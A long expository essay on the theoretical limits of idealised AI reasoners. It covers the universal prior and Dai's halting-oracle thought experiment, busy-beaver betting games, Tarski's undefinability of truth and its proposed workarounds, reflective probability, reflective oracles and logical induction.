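The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program gives the answer only if it stops, since a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can give the right answer in every case. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that applies H to D's own code, loops forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D whichever prediction it made.

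A halting oracle is an imagined device that always determines correctly whether a program halts. It can't be a program itself, but the idea is consistent as long as the device only has to handle ordinary programs, which can't use it.

The learner in Dai's story uses the universal prior, which the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Its hypotheses are all the computable ways of assigning probabilities to observations, and those with shorter programs get more weight. If the shortest program for a hypothesis is k bits long, the weight is about 2⁻ᵏ, or roughly one in a million for 20 bits and one in a trillion for 40. Switching to another programming language changes the weights by at most a constant factor. The learner predicts with a weighted average of its hypotheses, called a mixture. If x is a string of observations, the mixture gives it the probability

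ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

where μ₁(x) is the probability of x according to the first hypothesis, w₁ is that hypothesis's weight, and so on. If one of the hypotheses is true, the mixture's predictions will almost certainly converge to the correct probabilities, as Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains. But no program can compute the mixture. To list its hypotheses, a program would have to separate the programs that always produce a probability from those that get stuck, which is a version of the halting problem. Real systems can only approximate it.

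### The aliens' offer

In Dai's story, aliens tell us that some of the laws of physics are uncomputable and that they can build boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one question per hour. They give us a free sample, which we may not open. Scientists test it every way they can and find no mistakes. Many people want to buy a box, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. This AI uses the universal prior. None of its hypotheses describes a halting oracle, so it gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero, which no test result can raise, and attributes the correct answers to chance. Dai concluded that the universal prior does not fully capture what we mean by learning from experience, since enough evidence would persuade people that the claim was true.

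The AI could explain the box's answers without attributing them to chance. Suppose that the scientists submit a million programs in order of length, which would take them 114 years, and that the box classifies them all correctly. A short program can reproduce all million answers if it contains two numbers, the number of questions and the number of programs that stop. It runs the million programs in parallel, waits until that many have stopped, and classifies the rest as endless. Each of the two numbers takes about 20 bits, and the instructions take some fixed number of bits, c. This hypothesis therefore has a weight of about 2^−(40 + c), and the mixture must give the million correct answers at least that probability. Each time the AI considers the correct answer the less likely one, the probability it gives to the whole record falls by at least half, so this can happen at most about 40 +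 c times in the million questions.

So the AI would predict the box's answers almost perfectly while ruling out that the box was an oracle. It would adopt one computable explanation of the box after another, each fitting the answers so far. It could do this only because the mixture is uncomputable, so an AI that really used the universal prior would already have the kind of power it considers impossible.

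Replying to Dai in *RE: is induction unformalizable?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2005) objected that no evidence could help a finite mind distinguish "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with the resources I have". He thought that such a mind should give the two claims the same probability. Some computable box fits any finite set of answers, but the computable explanation gets longer as the tests continue. It must include the number of programs that halt, which takes another bit each time the number of questions doubles, while "it is a halting oracle" stays the same length. Someone who prefers simple explanations would eventually have a reason to switch to the oracle explanation, but the AI in the story cannot switch, however long the record gets.

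### Stronger priors

Basing the prior on a more powerful type of computer, one with a built-in halting oracle, would give the aliens' box a positive probability. But these computers have their own halting problem, which none of them can solve, and the new prior gives zero probability to a box that solves it. Dai pointed out that the same thing happens with every more powerful type of computer.

Sterkenburg gives a related proof that sets predictors against the same kind of demon as in Demski's post. If the predictor is computable, so is the demon's sequence, so no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this type of argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalize inductive logic. Sterkenburg shows that the same limit applies at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how strong an oracle is needed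 to solve them.

Dai had earlier proposed an alternative prior that measures an object's complexity by its shortest description in the language of formal set theory, which can define far more than programs can compute. A description of l symbols, in an alphabet of n symbols, contributes n⁻ˡ to the object's probability. This prior gives halting oracles nonzero probability, but it gives zero probability to a device that reports whether any given statement of set theory is true, because by Tarski's theorem no description within set theory can define that device.

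Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, gave a more general argument that does not involve aliens. Berry's paradox concerns phrases like "the smallest positive integer not definable in under a hundred words", which seems to define that integer in eleven words. Given any probability distribution P over infinitely many objects in a fixed order, let x be the first object with a probability below 1/3↑↑↑3. (In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s.) Such an object must exist because the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. We have just described x in one sentence, so a prior that favours things with short descriptions should give it a much higher probability than P does, and the same argument applies to every choice of P.

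Demski asked whether the argument depended on equating probability with brevity. Dai replied with a version that doesn't. It uses a second distribution, P′, which for each n gives probability 1/3ⁿ to the first object whose probability under P is below 1/3↑↑↑n, and is proportional to P elsewhere. If P were a mixture that included P′ with weight w, it would have to give every object at least w times its probability under P′. For any positive w, P fails to do this when n is large enough, so every prior leaves out some definable alternative.

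In a later post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai considered the objection that a description deserves no credit if nobody can use it to compute the object. He replied by asking how we could be sure that no uncomputable physics would ever let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us. That reply will persuade only people who already assign some probability to uncomputable physics. The second version avoids this problem, but it applies to people too. If a person's beliefs amount to a definable probability distribution, that distribution also leaves something out. People may have an advantage only because they are not strict Bayesians and can start taking a hypothesis seriously after hearing about it. A program could do the same, though it would no longer be following its original prior.

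### Uncomputable concepts in ordinary use

Demski had made a similar complaint in a 2007 blog post, *Why Turing Machines Aren't the Most General Type of Model*. He pointed out that some models are definable but not computable. His example was the set of all numbers that a program shorter than 100 kilobytes can print. One might try to list them by running every such program and recording the results, but many of the programs never finish, and there is no general way to recognise which. Whoever stops waiting may miss a number. (Strictly speaking, some larger program could simply contain this finite list. What no program can do is produce the right list for every size limit.)

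Demski thought that an AI should be able to use uncomputable models because physicists and mathematicians use them all the time, though he gave no example from physics. He also found it ironic that most theories that restrict an AI to computable models are themselves uncomputable, so a human can understand the principle behind the design, but an AI built on it could not. He proposed letting the AI use any model that formal logic can express. He conceded that, by Gödel's theorem, such a system could not fully comprehend itself, but he was not very concerned, because people seem to have the same limitation.

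In *The Importance of Uncomputable Models* (2009), Demski chose convergence as an everyday example. A dented soap bubble returns to a sphere, and a grasshopper's metabolism keeps its body in a steady state. He argued that we recognise objects by this tendency to return to the same condition. The corresponding question about a computation is whether its output will ever settle for good. This is harder than the halting problem. A halting oracle could tell us whether the output will change after any given step, but we might have to ask about infinitely many steps to learn that it never settles.

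Demski did not claim that people can do anything a computer cannot. He admitted that the two kinds of convergence differ, since a bubble recovers from outside disturbances and a computation has none. He thought the weakest point in his argument was that in practice we care about whether something settles *quickly*, which a program can check. He answered that the check may take more computation than reasoning abstractly about convergence. "It will stay round" summarizes many predictions about the next second, minute and hour. The concept would then be a useful abbreviation, and a system without it could still predict what bubbles do, but more slowly or clumsily.

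### At most 100 bits

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Dai that the universal prior is meant to predict as well as any computable reasoner, and doesn't have to assume that the universe is computable. A physicist who believes in uncomputable laws presumably still has a computable brain, so the prior, which is a mixture of every computable way of making predictions, already includes hers. The statistician Mark Schervish had drawn this distinction between the universe and the reasoner in 1985, when he remarked that nature is not, as far as he knew, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

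Yudkowsky's argument uses a score called log loss. A forecaster who gave a probability of p to what happened loses log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 50 per cent, 2 bits for 25 per cent and nothing for certainty. The losses over a sequence x add up to log₂(1/P(x)), where P(x) is the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence. Suppose that a computable predictor μ has weight w in the mixture. Since the mixture is a sum, and wμ(x) is one of its terms,

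ξ(x) ≥ wμ(x), and therefore log₂(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/μ(x)) + log₂(1/w).

If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the mixture can lose at most 100 bits more than μ over all time. It could reach this limit by giving a probability of 50 per cent to each of a hundred events to which μ gave 100 per cent, or 99 per cent to each of about 6,900 such events. The derivation does not assume that any hypothesis is true, so the bound holds for every sequence, including the answers of a real halting oracle.

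Dai accepted that a person with a computable mind could not beat the universal prior at prediction. Someone who trusts the box might never expect a program to stop once the box has labeled it endless. This rule is computable, so the AI's predictions can never be worse than the rule's by more than a fixed amount, even though the AI assigns zero probability to the belief that justifies the rule.

That fixed amount may be large. If the shortest program that makes the same predictions as a certain physicist is a gigabyte long, its weight is 2 to the power of minus 8 billion, and the bound is 8 billion bits. The guarantee also applies only to the ideal mixture, which is uncomputable. As Sterkenburg notes, anyone who approximates the mixture has to decide when to stop calculating and use the current answer. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, which cannot be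 universal.

The bound also doesn't settle whether the AI loses anything by lacking an explicit belief in the oracle. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011), only predictions matter for making good decisions, and the models behind them don't matter in themselves. But people also care about things they will never observe. Suppose an engineer has to put one of two computers on a space probe that will never send back a signal, and she wants the one whose program will run forever. If she trusts the box, she can use it to choose. Predictions about her own future observations can't help her, because she will observe the same thing whichever computer she sends. An AI making this choice would need some way to represent what happens on the probe other than by predicting its own observations.

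### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Good probabilities can also lead to bad decisions. Dai imagined a being with unlimited computing power that always outputs the opposite of the bit the universal predictor guesses, so the predictor is wrong every time. The rule "always guess 0" is right whenever the predictor guesses 1. That happens infinitely often, because if the predictor guessed only 0 from some point on, every later bit would be 1 and it would learn to guess 1. This trivial rule's lead over the universal prior in correct guesses therefore grows without limit.

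Yudkowsky expected the predictor's probabilities to approach 50 per cent, which would keep its excess log loss finite. His bound proves this. The hypothesis that the symbols are fair coin tosses loses exactly 1 bit per symbol. The predictor loses at least 1 bit per symbol because it is always wrong, but its total loss can exceed that of the coin hypothesis only by a fixed amount, so its average excess per symbol shrinks to zero. If the predictor had to stake £1 on every symbol, it would still lose £1 every time, even though it rated the other side of the bet almost as good.

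Shane Legg's paper *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) applies the same construction to predictors that are themselves programs. The demon needs only a copy of the predictor and a few lines of code to reverse its guesses, so every computable predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate must therefore be at least about n bits long. Legg concluded that a powerful general predictor cannot be a short, elegant program. This limit is more serious for a real AI than the alien box, because ordinary programs can generate the sequences that the AI cannot learn.

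Even without a demon, a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false drifts towards the least bad one. Suppose a source produces 1s 90 per cent of the time, but the learner considers only the frequencies 50 and 80 per cent. The first hypothesis has an average log loss of 1 bit per symbol, and the second about 0.52. After a hundred symbols, the odds in favour of 80 per cent will typically be hundreds of trillions to one. The learner will be virtually certain of a false hypothesis, and its forecasts will remain 10 percentage points too low. If two hypotheses are equally bad, the learner may never settle. When the source is a fair coin and the learner considers only 40 and 60 per cent, it will swing forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

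The universal prior is less vulnerable because it can learn a pattern that covers only part of a sequence. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) considered sequences in which every second symbol repeats the one before it and the others are arbitrary. If the arbitrary symbols are uncomputable, the whole sequence lies outside the hypothesis space, and the usual guarantees do not apply. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the universal prior still learns to predict the repeated symbols. More generally, if a computable rule correctly predicts some of the symbols and makes no prediction about the rest, the prior's predictions for those symbols converge to the rule's. This result requires a normalised version of the prior, in which the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1. The more common version reserves some probability for the sequence ending, and it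 can fail even on the repeated symbols.

### Betting on busy beavers

Yudkowsky asked for a bad bet that did not depend on a superintelligent adversary. Dai answered with a game based on the busy-beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states can take before it stops, starting from a blank tape. For one to five states, the numbers are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. No program can calculate BB(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem. One could run any n-state machine for BB(n) steps, and if it was still running, it would never stop.

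The game uses a sequence of BB(1) 1s and a 0, then BB(2) 1s and a 0, then BB(4) 1s and a 0, and so on, doubling the number of states each time. In each round, the player bets on the next symbol. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the symbol is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 always pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰. To maximize the expected payoff, the player should therefore bet on 0 only if its probability is above 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

A person who knows how the sequence works should bet on 1 after the first few rounds. By the time the next 0 appears, many small payments will total BB(2ⁿ⁺¹)/2¹⁰⁰, far more than the single payment of 1 for predicting the 0. She can prove this without knowing any of the numbers.

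Dai argued that a player using the universal prior would do infinitely worse. After the run of BB(2ⁿ) 1s, some later rounds are easy to describe, such as round 2 × BB(2ⁿ). Given the history so far, a short program is enough to express the hypothesis that the next 0 comes in that round. Dai inferred that the player would give this hypothesis a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and bet on 0. The 0 does not come, so the player forgoes 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Such rounds follow every 0, so he thought the losses would continue forever.

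Lattimore and colleagues' theorem shows that this does not follow. A program can work out from the history when a round of the form 2 × BB(2ⁿ) has arrived, and predict a 1. This rule is always right apart from a few early exceptions, which the program can skip. The player's probability for 0 in those rounds must therefore tend to zero, and once it is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the player stops betting on 0 there. Dai did not take into account that a hypothesis predicting a 0 this time has to distinguish this round from all the earlier ones where no 0 came, and that such hypotheses eventually have a negligible share of the total weight.

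The theorem's proof relied on an unpublished result. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, report that they could not find a public version of it, and they give a different proof. They show that the squares of the probabilities given to the wrong symbol, added up over the rounds that a computable pattern determines, have a finite sum. Each mistaken bet on 0 requires a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which adds more than 2⁻²⁰⁰ to this sum, so there can be only finitely many such bets. For some patterns, the sum of the unsquared probabilities can slowly grow beyond any limit.

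Dai's claim might still be true for other rounds. The theorem requires a rule that always finishes its calculation on the actual history. A short program might pick out a round after some 0s and never finish after others, and the theorem does not cover the rounds it picks. Dai's argument therefore doesn't establish an infinite loss, although nothing here rules one out.

Yudkowsky's bound does not settle the matter either. A player who gives 0 a probability of 2⁻⁹⁹ when a 1 comes loses only about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ bits, so 100 bits would be enough for more than 10³¹ mistaken bets. The bound also compares total losses. A computable predictor that is almost certain of a 1 in every round loses many bits whenever a 0 comes. The universal prior may lose fewer in those rounds, in which case it could make any number of tiny mistakes in between and still satisfy the bound.

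Dai also proposed a version in which 0s come more often, in case anyone objected that the busy-beaver numbers grow too fast. The length of each run of 1s is the smallest number that no program of 100 bits or fewer can produce from the earlier lengths. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ such programs, so no run is longer than 2¹⁰¹. Betting on 1 throughout a run therefore earns at most 2, while betting on 0 throughout earns 1. If the run is shorter than 2¹⁰⁰, betting on 0 is better. This version is weaker than the original, where the advantage of betting on 1 grows without limit.

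### Finite names for uncomputable quantities

Dai's discussion of the game contains a better argument, which does not depend on who wins. Suppose a person believes the next symbol will be 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). She could never write out either number, but she can prove that BB(101) is larger, because adding one state to the longest-running 100-state machine can make it run for another step. The expected payoff is therefore more than 1, so she should prefer the bet to a certain payment of 1. A computable reasoner can thus express a belief in finite notation and act on it correctly without being able to calculate the probability.

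Demski suggested describing such beliefs as incompletely specified probability distributions, since the reasoner can prove some facts about them but not others. In many decisions she cannot prove which option has the higher expected value. Dai said that deciding in those cases would require a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, and that he did not have one.

A computer can handle the notation as well as a person can. Each busy-beaver number is computable, because a program can simulate the machine that sets the record. For BB(100), such a program needs only about 1,700 bits to describe the machine. For BB(2¹⁰⁰), the description would be far too long to store anywhere, and the universal prior gives the number a correspondingly tiny weight. But a proof checker can still use the expression "BB(2¹⁰⁰)" as easily as any other.

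A Turing-universal system can also store a definition of a halting oracle and derive theorems from it. But the AI in Dai's story cannot believe that one exists, because its designers allowed it only hypotheses that compute probabilities for observations. More processing power would not change this, but a design that also assigned probabilities to statements in formal logic could, at least for the oracle in the story.

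### Agents that have to predict each other

The universal prior also excludes other agents that use the universal prior. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI combines the prior with a rule for choosing the actions it predicts will bring the most reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so if two such agents share an environment, neither has a hypothesis that correctly describes the other. Game theorists say the agents lack a "grain of truth", meaning that they give zero probability to the strategy the other player is using. Giving both agents a halting oracle would not help, because each would then be too powerful for the other's enlarged set of hypotheses to describe.

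*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds on a way out of this regress called a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the output probabilities of machines that can consult it. A machine like D can ask which output it is more likely to produce and then produce the other. The oracle can still answer correctly because it may answer at random when the two outputs are equally likely. If it gives each answer half the time, the machine produces each output half the time, and neither answer is wrong. According to the paper, Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that a program can approximate some of them by giving answers that eventually settle. They also defined a set of environments that includes agents whose universal mixture ranges over that same set, so these agents can assign each other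 positive probability.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this to agents that predict both their own actions and their surroundings. A 2023 proposal for such an agent, Self-AIXI, had left open whether its mixture of possible strategies gave enough weight to the strategy it actually followed. The 2025 paper shows that reflective oracles, or a new variant called a reflective universal inductor, can guarantee that it does. These agents have a grain of truth about themselves and each other, but their hypotheses still do not include a box that solves the halting problem for machines with a reflective oracle, so Dai's problem would recur if the aliens sold that more powerful box.

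## The machine's own concept of truth

Dai's prior based on set theory gave zero probability to a box that reports whether any given statement of set theory is true. Other languages have the same limitation. Tarski proved in the 1930s that no sufficiently strong classical language can define truth for its own sentences. (In a classical language, every sentence is either true or false, and never both.) Demski's worry about expressive completeness is based on this theorem.

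A truth predicate is an expression that applies to exactly the true sentences of a language. People can do without one for single sentences, since they can say that snow is white instead of saying that "snow is white" is true. It is useful for endorsing sentences without repeating them. A speaker can say "everything the witness said was true" even without knowing all of what the witness said, or "every theorem of these axioms is true" when there are infinitely many theorems. An AI would need such an expression to state that its own reasoning is reliable, or that some of its beliefs are false when it doesn't know which.

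### A sentence equivalent to its own untruth

The theorem concerns languages that can refer to their own sentences. Arithmetic can do this indirectly. A computer stores a text as a string of bits, which is also a number, so every sentence has a number, and a formula about numbers can serve as a formula about sentences. Let "φ", in quotation marks, stand for the number of the sentence φ. A truth predicate T has to satisfy

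T("φ") ↔ φ

for every sentence φ, where ↔ means "if and only if". Tarski's theorem is that no formula of arithmetic does so.

To see why, take the formula with number n, write n in place of its variable x, and let s(n) be the number of the resulting sentence. A short program can calculate s, so arithmetic can define it. If arithmetic could also define T, then "not T(s(x))" would be one of its formulas and would have some number m. Writing m in place of x gives the sentence

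L: not T(s(m))

But s(m) is the number of the sentence that results from substituting m into formula number m, and that sentence is L. So L ↔ not T("L"). The condition on T requires T("L") ↔ L, so T("L") ↔ not T("L"), which is a contradiction.

L is a formal version of the liar paradox, "this sentence is not true". Demski and a co-author point out in *Infinitesimally False* that such self-reference is hard to forbid. The proof builds it from an ordinary operation on numbers. *Godel, Tarski, Church, and the Liar* counts natural languages among the systems that allow it. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies the theorem to AI to show that a system that reasons in the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for all its own arithmetical sentences.

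The language cannot define its own truth predicate. A designer can add a truth predicate for the old language as a new primitive, but the enlarged language then has sentences containing that primitive, and no truth predicate that covers all of its sentences. Every classical language of this strength can be extended to one that expresses more, so none is maximally general.

The missing concept is also one that humans have, at least for any particular language. Mathematicians define truth for arithmetic within set theory. They start with the equations and then stipulate, for example, that "every number has property F" is true if F holds of 0, of 1, of 2 and so on. An AI confined to arithmetic would lack this concept, which appears in logic textbooks.

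The machine would still have most of what a concept of truth is useful for. Arithmetic can define truth for all of its sentences with up to any fixed number of switches, such as ten, between "for every" and "there is". "For every number there is a larger prime" has one switch. Arithmetic lacks only a single formula that covers every number of switches.

### A ladder of languages

Tarski accepted the result and arranged languages in a hierarchy. The first language has no truth predicate. The second has a predicate, true₀, that applies to sentences of the first. The third has true₁, which applies to sentences of the first two, and so on. This blocks the liar paradox. The sentence "this sentence is not true₀" belongs to the second language, and true₀ applies only to sentences of the first, so the sentence is true without contradiction.

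People don't attach levels to the word "true", and sometimes they couldn't. In 1975 the philosopher Saul Kripke gave the example of John Dean asserting that everything Richard Nixon says about Watergate is false, while Nixon asserts the same about Dean. Each statement would have to be on a higher level than the other. Yet a listener who knows that Dean has said one true thing about Watergate can easily tell that Nixon's statement is false. The hierarchy also has no place for general statements about itself. "Every language in the hierarchy lacks a truth predicate for its own sentences" is about every level, so it can't be stated at any of them. An AI that used the hierarchy could move up a level whenever it needed to, but it could not state why it would always have to move up again.

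### Sentences that are neither true nor false

Kripke showed that one truth predicate can serve a whole language if some sentences have no truth value. He built the predicate in stages, starting with one that applies to nothing. At that point a sentence like "snow is white" gets its value from the facts. At the next stage "'snow is white' is true" becomes true, at the stage after that the sentence that attributes truth to that one does, and so on. No sentence loses its value, so eventually a further stage changes nothing. From then on, φ and T("φ") are both true, both false or both without a value. Nixon's statement gets a value as soon as one of Dean's other statements is true. The liar sentence never gets one, because it would need to have a value already.

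Anyone who follows this construction will conclude that the liar is not true, but in Kripke's language "the liar is not true" is equivalent to the liar and so has no value either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects that such languages have no predicate for being undefined, and that they leave many harmless statements about self-reference undefined. For example, "no sentence is both true and false" has no value, because it has none when applied to the liar. An AI that thought in this language could never assert that law of logic, although it could follow it.

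If the designer adds a word for "undefined", the paradox comes back as "this sentence is false or undefined". *Infinitesimally False* studies this problem in a logic that Jan Łukasiewicz devised, in which truth values can lie between 0 (false) and 1 (true). If ½ is the only extra value, the liar sentence gets ½. But "this sentence is neither true nor half-true" cannot have any of these three values, since it would be false if it were true or half-true, and true if it were false. Adding ¼ allows a similar sentence about ¼, and the same happens with any finite number of values.

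Allowing every real number from 0 to 1 as a truth value solves the problem for any finite set of sentences. A stricter liar sentence, whose value must equal 1 minus twice itself, gets ⅓. But the language can't have a predicate for "exactly false", only predicates that vary smoothly with the value. Even with this restriction, an infinite series of sentences that Greg Restall found in 1994 breaks the system. The first sentence is true to the extent that some sentence in the series is false, and the others are stricter and stricter versions of the first. If the first falls short of 1 by some amount, the later ones fall short by two, three and more times as much, until one has the value 0. That makes the first completely true. But if the first is completely true, so are all the others, which makes the first completely false. Demski and his co-author suggest letting the first sentence fall short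 of 1 by an infinitesimal amount. They have not proved that this works, and they admit that it might only produce another hierarchy, in which each theory can express truth for the smaller ones.

The mathematician Nik Weaver argued in *Truth and the liar paradox* (2011) that such failures are typical: someone solves the paradox by restricting which sentences are acceptable, then breaks the restriction by stating or justifying it. His own solution, set out in *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025), applies the condition T("φ") ↔ φ only to meaningful sentences. He reasons in intuitionistic logic, so he can't assume that a sentence is either meaningful or not. He can then prove that the liar is not meaningless, and that if it were meaningful, there would be a proof that 0 equals 1. In classical logic, it would follow that the liar is meaningful, and so that there is such a proof. Intuitionistic logic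 doesn't allow the step from "not meaningless" to "meaningful", and Weaver has proved that his system is consistent. But he cannot determine whether the liar is meaningful, so for now he regards the question of whether it is true as senseless.

The most recent system of this type comes with a computer-checked proof. *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) defines a truth predicate for the full language of a strong arithmetic inside that arithmetic. The system avoids Tarski's theorem because it is *paracomplete*, meaning that sometimes neither a sentence nor its negation holds. It also interprets "for every number" in terms of its own search for proofs, so its notion of truth is probably narrower than the textbook one, under which a statement about all numbers can be true even if no search would ever confirm it.

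### One name for every gap

*Back to AI*, a page of posts from Demski's blog, includes a December 2008 attempt to name every gap of this kind. Demski started with any theory of truth that leaves some sentences without a value. Defenders of such theories often say that one cannot really speak of these sentences as a class, but they have to refer to the class to say so. Demski therefore called the class "1-meaningless" and added that term to the language. The new language had its own gap, which he called "2-meaningless", and so on.

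Demski then went past the finite numbers and defined a type of meaninglessness for every ordinal. Ordinals number the positions in a sequence that doesn't stop at infinity. After 1, 2, 3 and all the other finite numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω + ω. This seemed to leave no gap, because a final gap would need an ordinal larger than every ordinal, including itself, which is impossible.

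This satisfied him for a few weeks, although he had noticed early on that he didn't know how to treat the sentence "This sentence is either false or some type of meaningless". Each of his languages could refer only to the types of meaninglessness below some level, but "some type of meaningless" refers to all of them, and there is no level above them all. He called this obstacle "either a brick wall or a gaping ravine". He could forbid the phrase, but he would have to use it to explain what he was forbidding. He could let the sentence be both true and false, but he expected to want new notation for the gaps in that theory. Or he could introduce "super-meaningless" and begin again, which would mean counting past all the ordinals.

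His argument did show that no single level was missing, but he had no way to speak of all levels together, which Tarski's hierarchy also leaves out. A machine would get stuck earlier, because it can use only the ordinals it has a notation for, and any notation that a program can fully handle stops at some ordinal.

### Probabilities that refer to themselves

A system might describe its own confidence in sentences instead of their truth. In "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász considered a function P that gives every sentence a probability. P must be coherent, so contradictions get 0, logical truths get 1, and P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). The language also contains a symbol for P, so it can include sentences about the system's own probabilities.

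We would like the system to be right about these probabilities, but *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why it cannot be exactly right. Suppose that for all rational numbers a and b, P(φ) lies between a and b if and only if the system is certain that it does. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P('G') < 1". If P(G) is less than 1, the system is certain of this and hence of G, so P(G) is 1, a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, the system is certain of G and hence that P(G) is less than 1, so by the assumption P(G) is less than 1, which is again a contradiction.

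Christiano and his colleagues kept only one direction. Their reflection principle is that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.

Now P(G) can be 1. The system then wrongly assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is below 1, but it also assigns probability 1 to the difference being less than a millionth, a billionth or any other positive fraction it can express.

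Yudkowsky's example in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* is the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If the system gave it 40 per cent, the principle would make the system certain that the probability was above 30 per cent, and so that the statement was false. The probability would then have to be 0. If the system gave it 20 per cent, it would be certain that the statement was true, so the probability would have to be 1. Only 30 per cent is possible. The system is certain that the probability is between 29.99 and 30.01 per cent, but not whether it is below 30 per cent. It gives a 30 per cent chance that it is, which matches the probability it gives the statement.

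Christiano and his colleagues used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such a P exists. They matched each coherent assignment with the set of assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement placing one of the original assignment's probabilities in an interval. They verified the theorem's conditions, so at least one assignment must belong to its own set. Any such assignment satisfies the reflection principle.

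The proof gives no way to calculate P, and no program could calculate it if P is certain of the usual axioms of arithmetic. A program that calculated P could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept each one or its negation, choosing one whose probability, given the earlier choices, was above a third. The accepted sentences would form a consistent set that settled every question in arithmetic, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a set.

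P also cannot be certain of the general statement that it satisfies the reflection principle, because a contradiction would follow. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) derives a contradiction from a minimal set of axioms and the rule that whoever is certain of a sentence is certain of being certain of it. Let λ be equivalent to "the system is not certain of λ". If the system were certain of λ, it would be certain of being certain of λ, and so certain that λ was false. It therefore cannot be certain of λ. But this proves λ, and the system is certain of whatever it proves, so it is certain of λ, which is a contradiction. Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* extends Kripke's method to probabilities and uses a truth predicate to state rules of this kind.

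A reflective P may also be a poor guide to action. A comment on Yudkowsky's post describes an agent that can take a sure payment of 5 or a gamble that pays 10 if a certain liar-like sentence is false and nothing if it is true. The sentence has a probability of 10 per cent, so the gamble looks better. But the commenter believed that some reflective assignments make the agent certain to take the 5, because under them the sentence is probably true in the infinitely unlikely case that the agent gambles. If so, the agent would need a further rule for choosing which P to use.

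Christiano and his colleagues concluded that Tarski's theorem is an obstacle, in a sense, only because complete certainty requires infinite precision. That is true of the liar, but P still isn't a truth predicate. It represents how confident the system is, and the system can be confident and wrong. Making P perfectly accurate would run into Tarski's theorem again. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers probabilities that obey the logician Haim Gaifman's condition: anyone certain of "F holds of n" for each number n is also certain of "F holds of every number". If such a probability function starts from correct arithmetic, it gives 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Defining it within arithmetic would therefore define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

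### Oracles and markets

Reflective oracles, which let agents with a universal mixture predict each other, avoid paradox in a similar way. They may answer at random in exact borderline cases, much as P leaves uncertain which side of 30 per cent its value is on.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses these oracles to construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and, for every reasonable prior over the set, a best response to that prior. In a known repeated game, players who start with beliefs over this set come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain much by changing strategy alone. All the players must use the same oracle, which is a strong assumption when different people have built them. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program's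 guesses about them eventually settle on the right answer. Arithmetic can define anything limit-computable, so by Tarski's theorem these oracles cannot contain the truth about all of arithmetic. They answer questions about what machines output, which is enough for predicting other players.

Logical induction deals with sentences again and, unlike the 2013 result, comes with an algorithm. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), it assigns prices to sentences of arithmetic as if they were stocks, while a slow process of deduction keeps proving theorems. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true. The prices must prevent any trader who uses a reasonably fast program and risks a limited amount from making unlimited profits.

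*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) applies this to a series of liar sentences, one for each day, each true if its own price that day is below 50 per cent. If the price stayed at 40 per cent, the sentences would all be true, and a trader could profit by buying at 0.40 and collecting 1. If it stayed at 60 per cent, they would all be false, and a trader could profit by selling. The price therefore approaches 50 per cent, and no fast trader can reliably predict whether it will be slightly above or slightly below. The market also becomes accurate about its own prices. When a sentence's price lies within some interval with a little room to spare, the market comes to assign a probability close to 1 to the statement that it does. The room needed shrinks to zero over time.

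The algorithm can exist because the prices on any given day are not fully coherent. For instance, two equivalent sentences may have different prices. The prices become coherent in the limit, but no program can compute the limit. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Nor do the prices reveal every truth, because if neither a sentence nor its negation is provable, its price settles strictly between 0 and 1.

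### Becoming a different system

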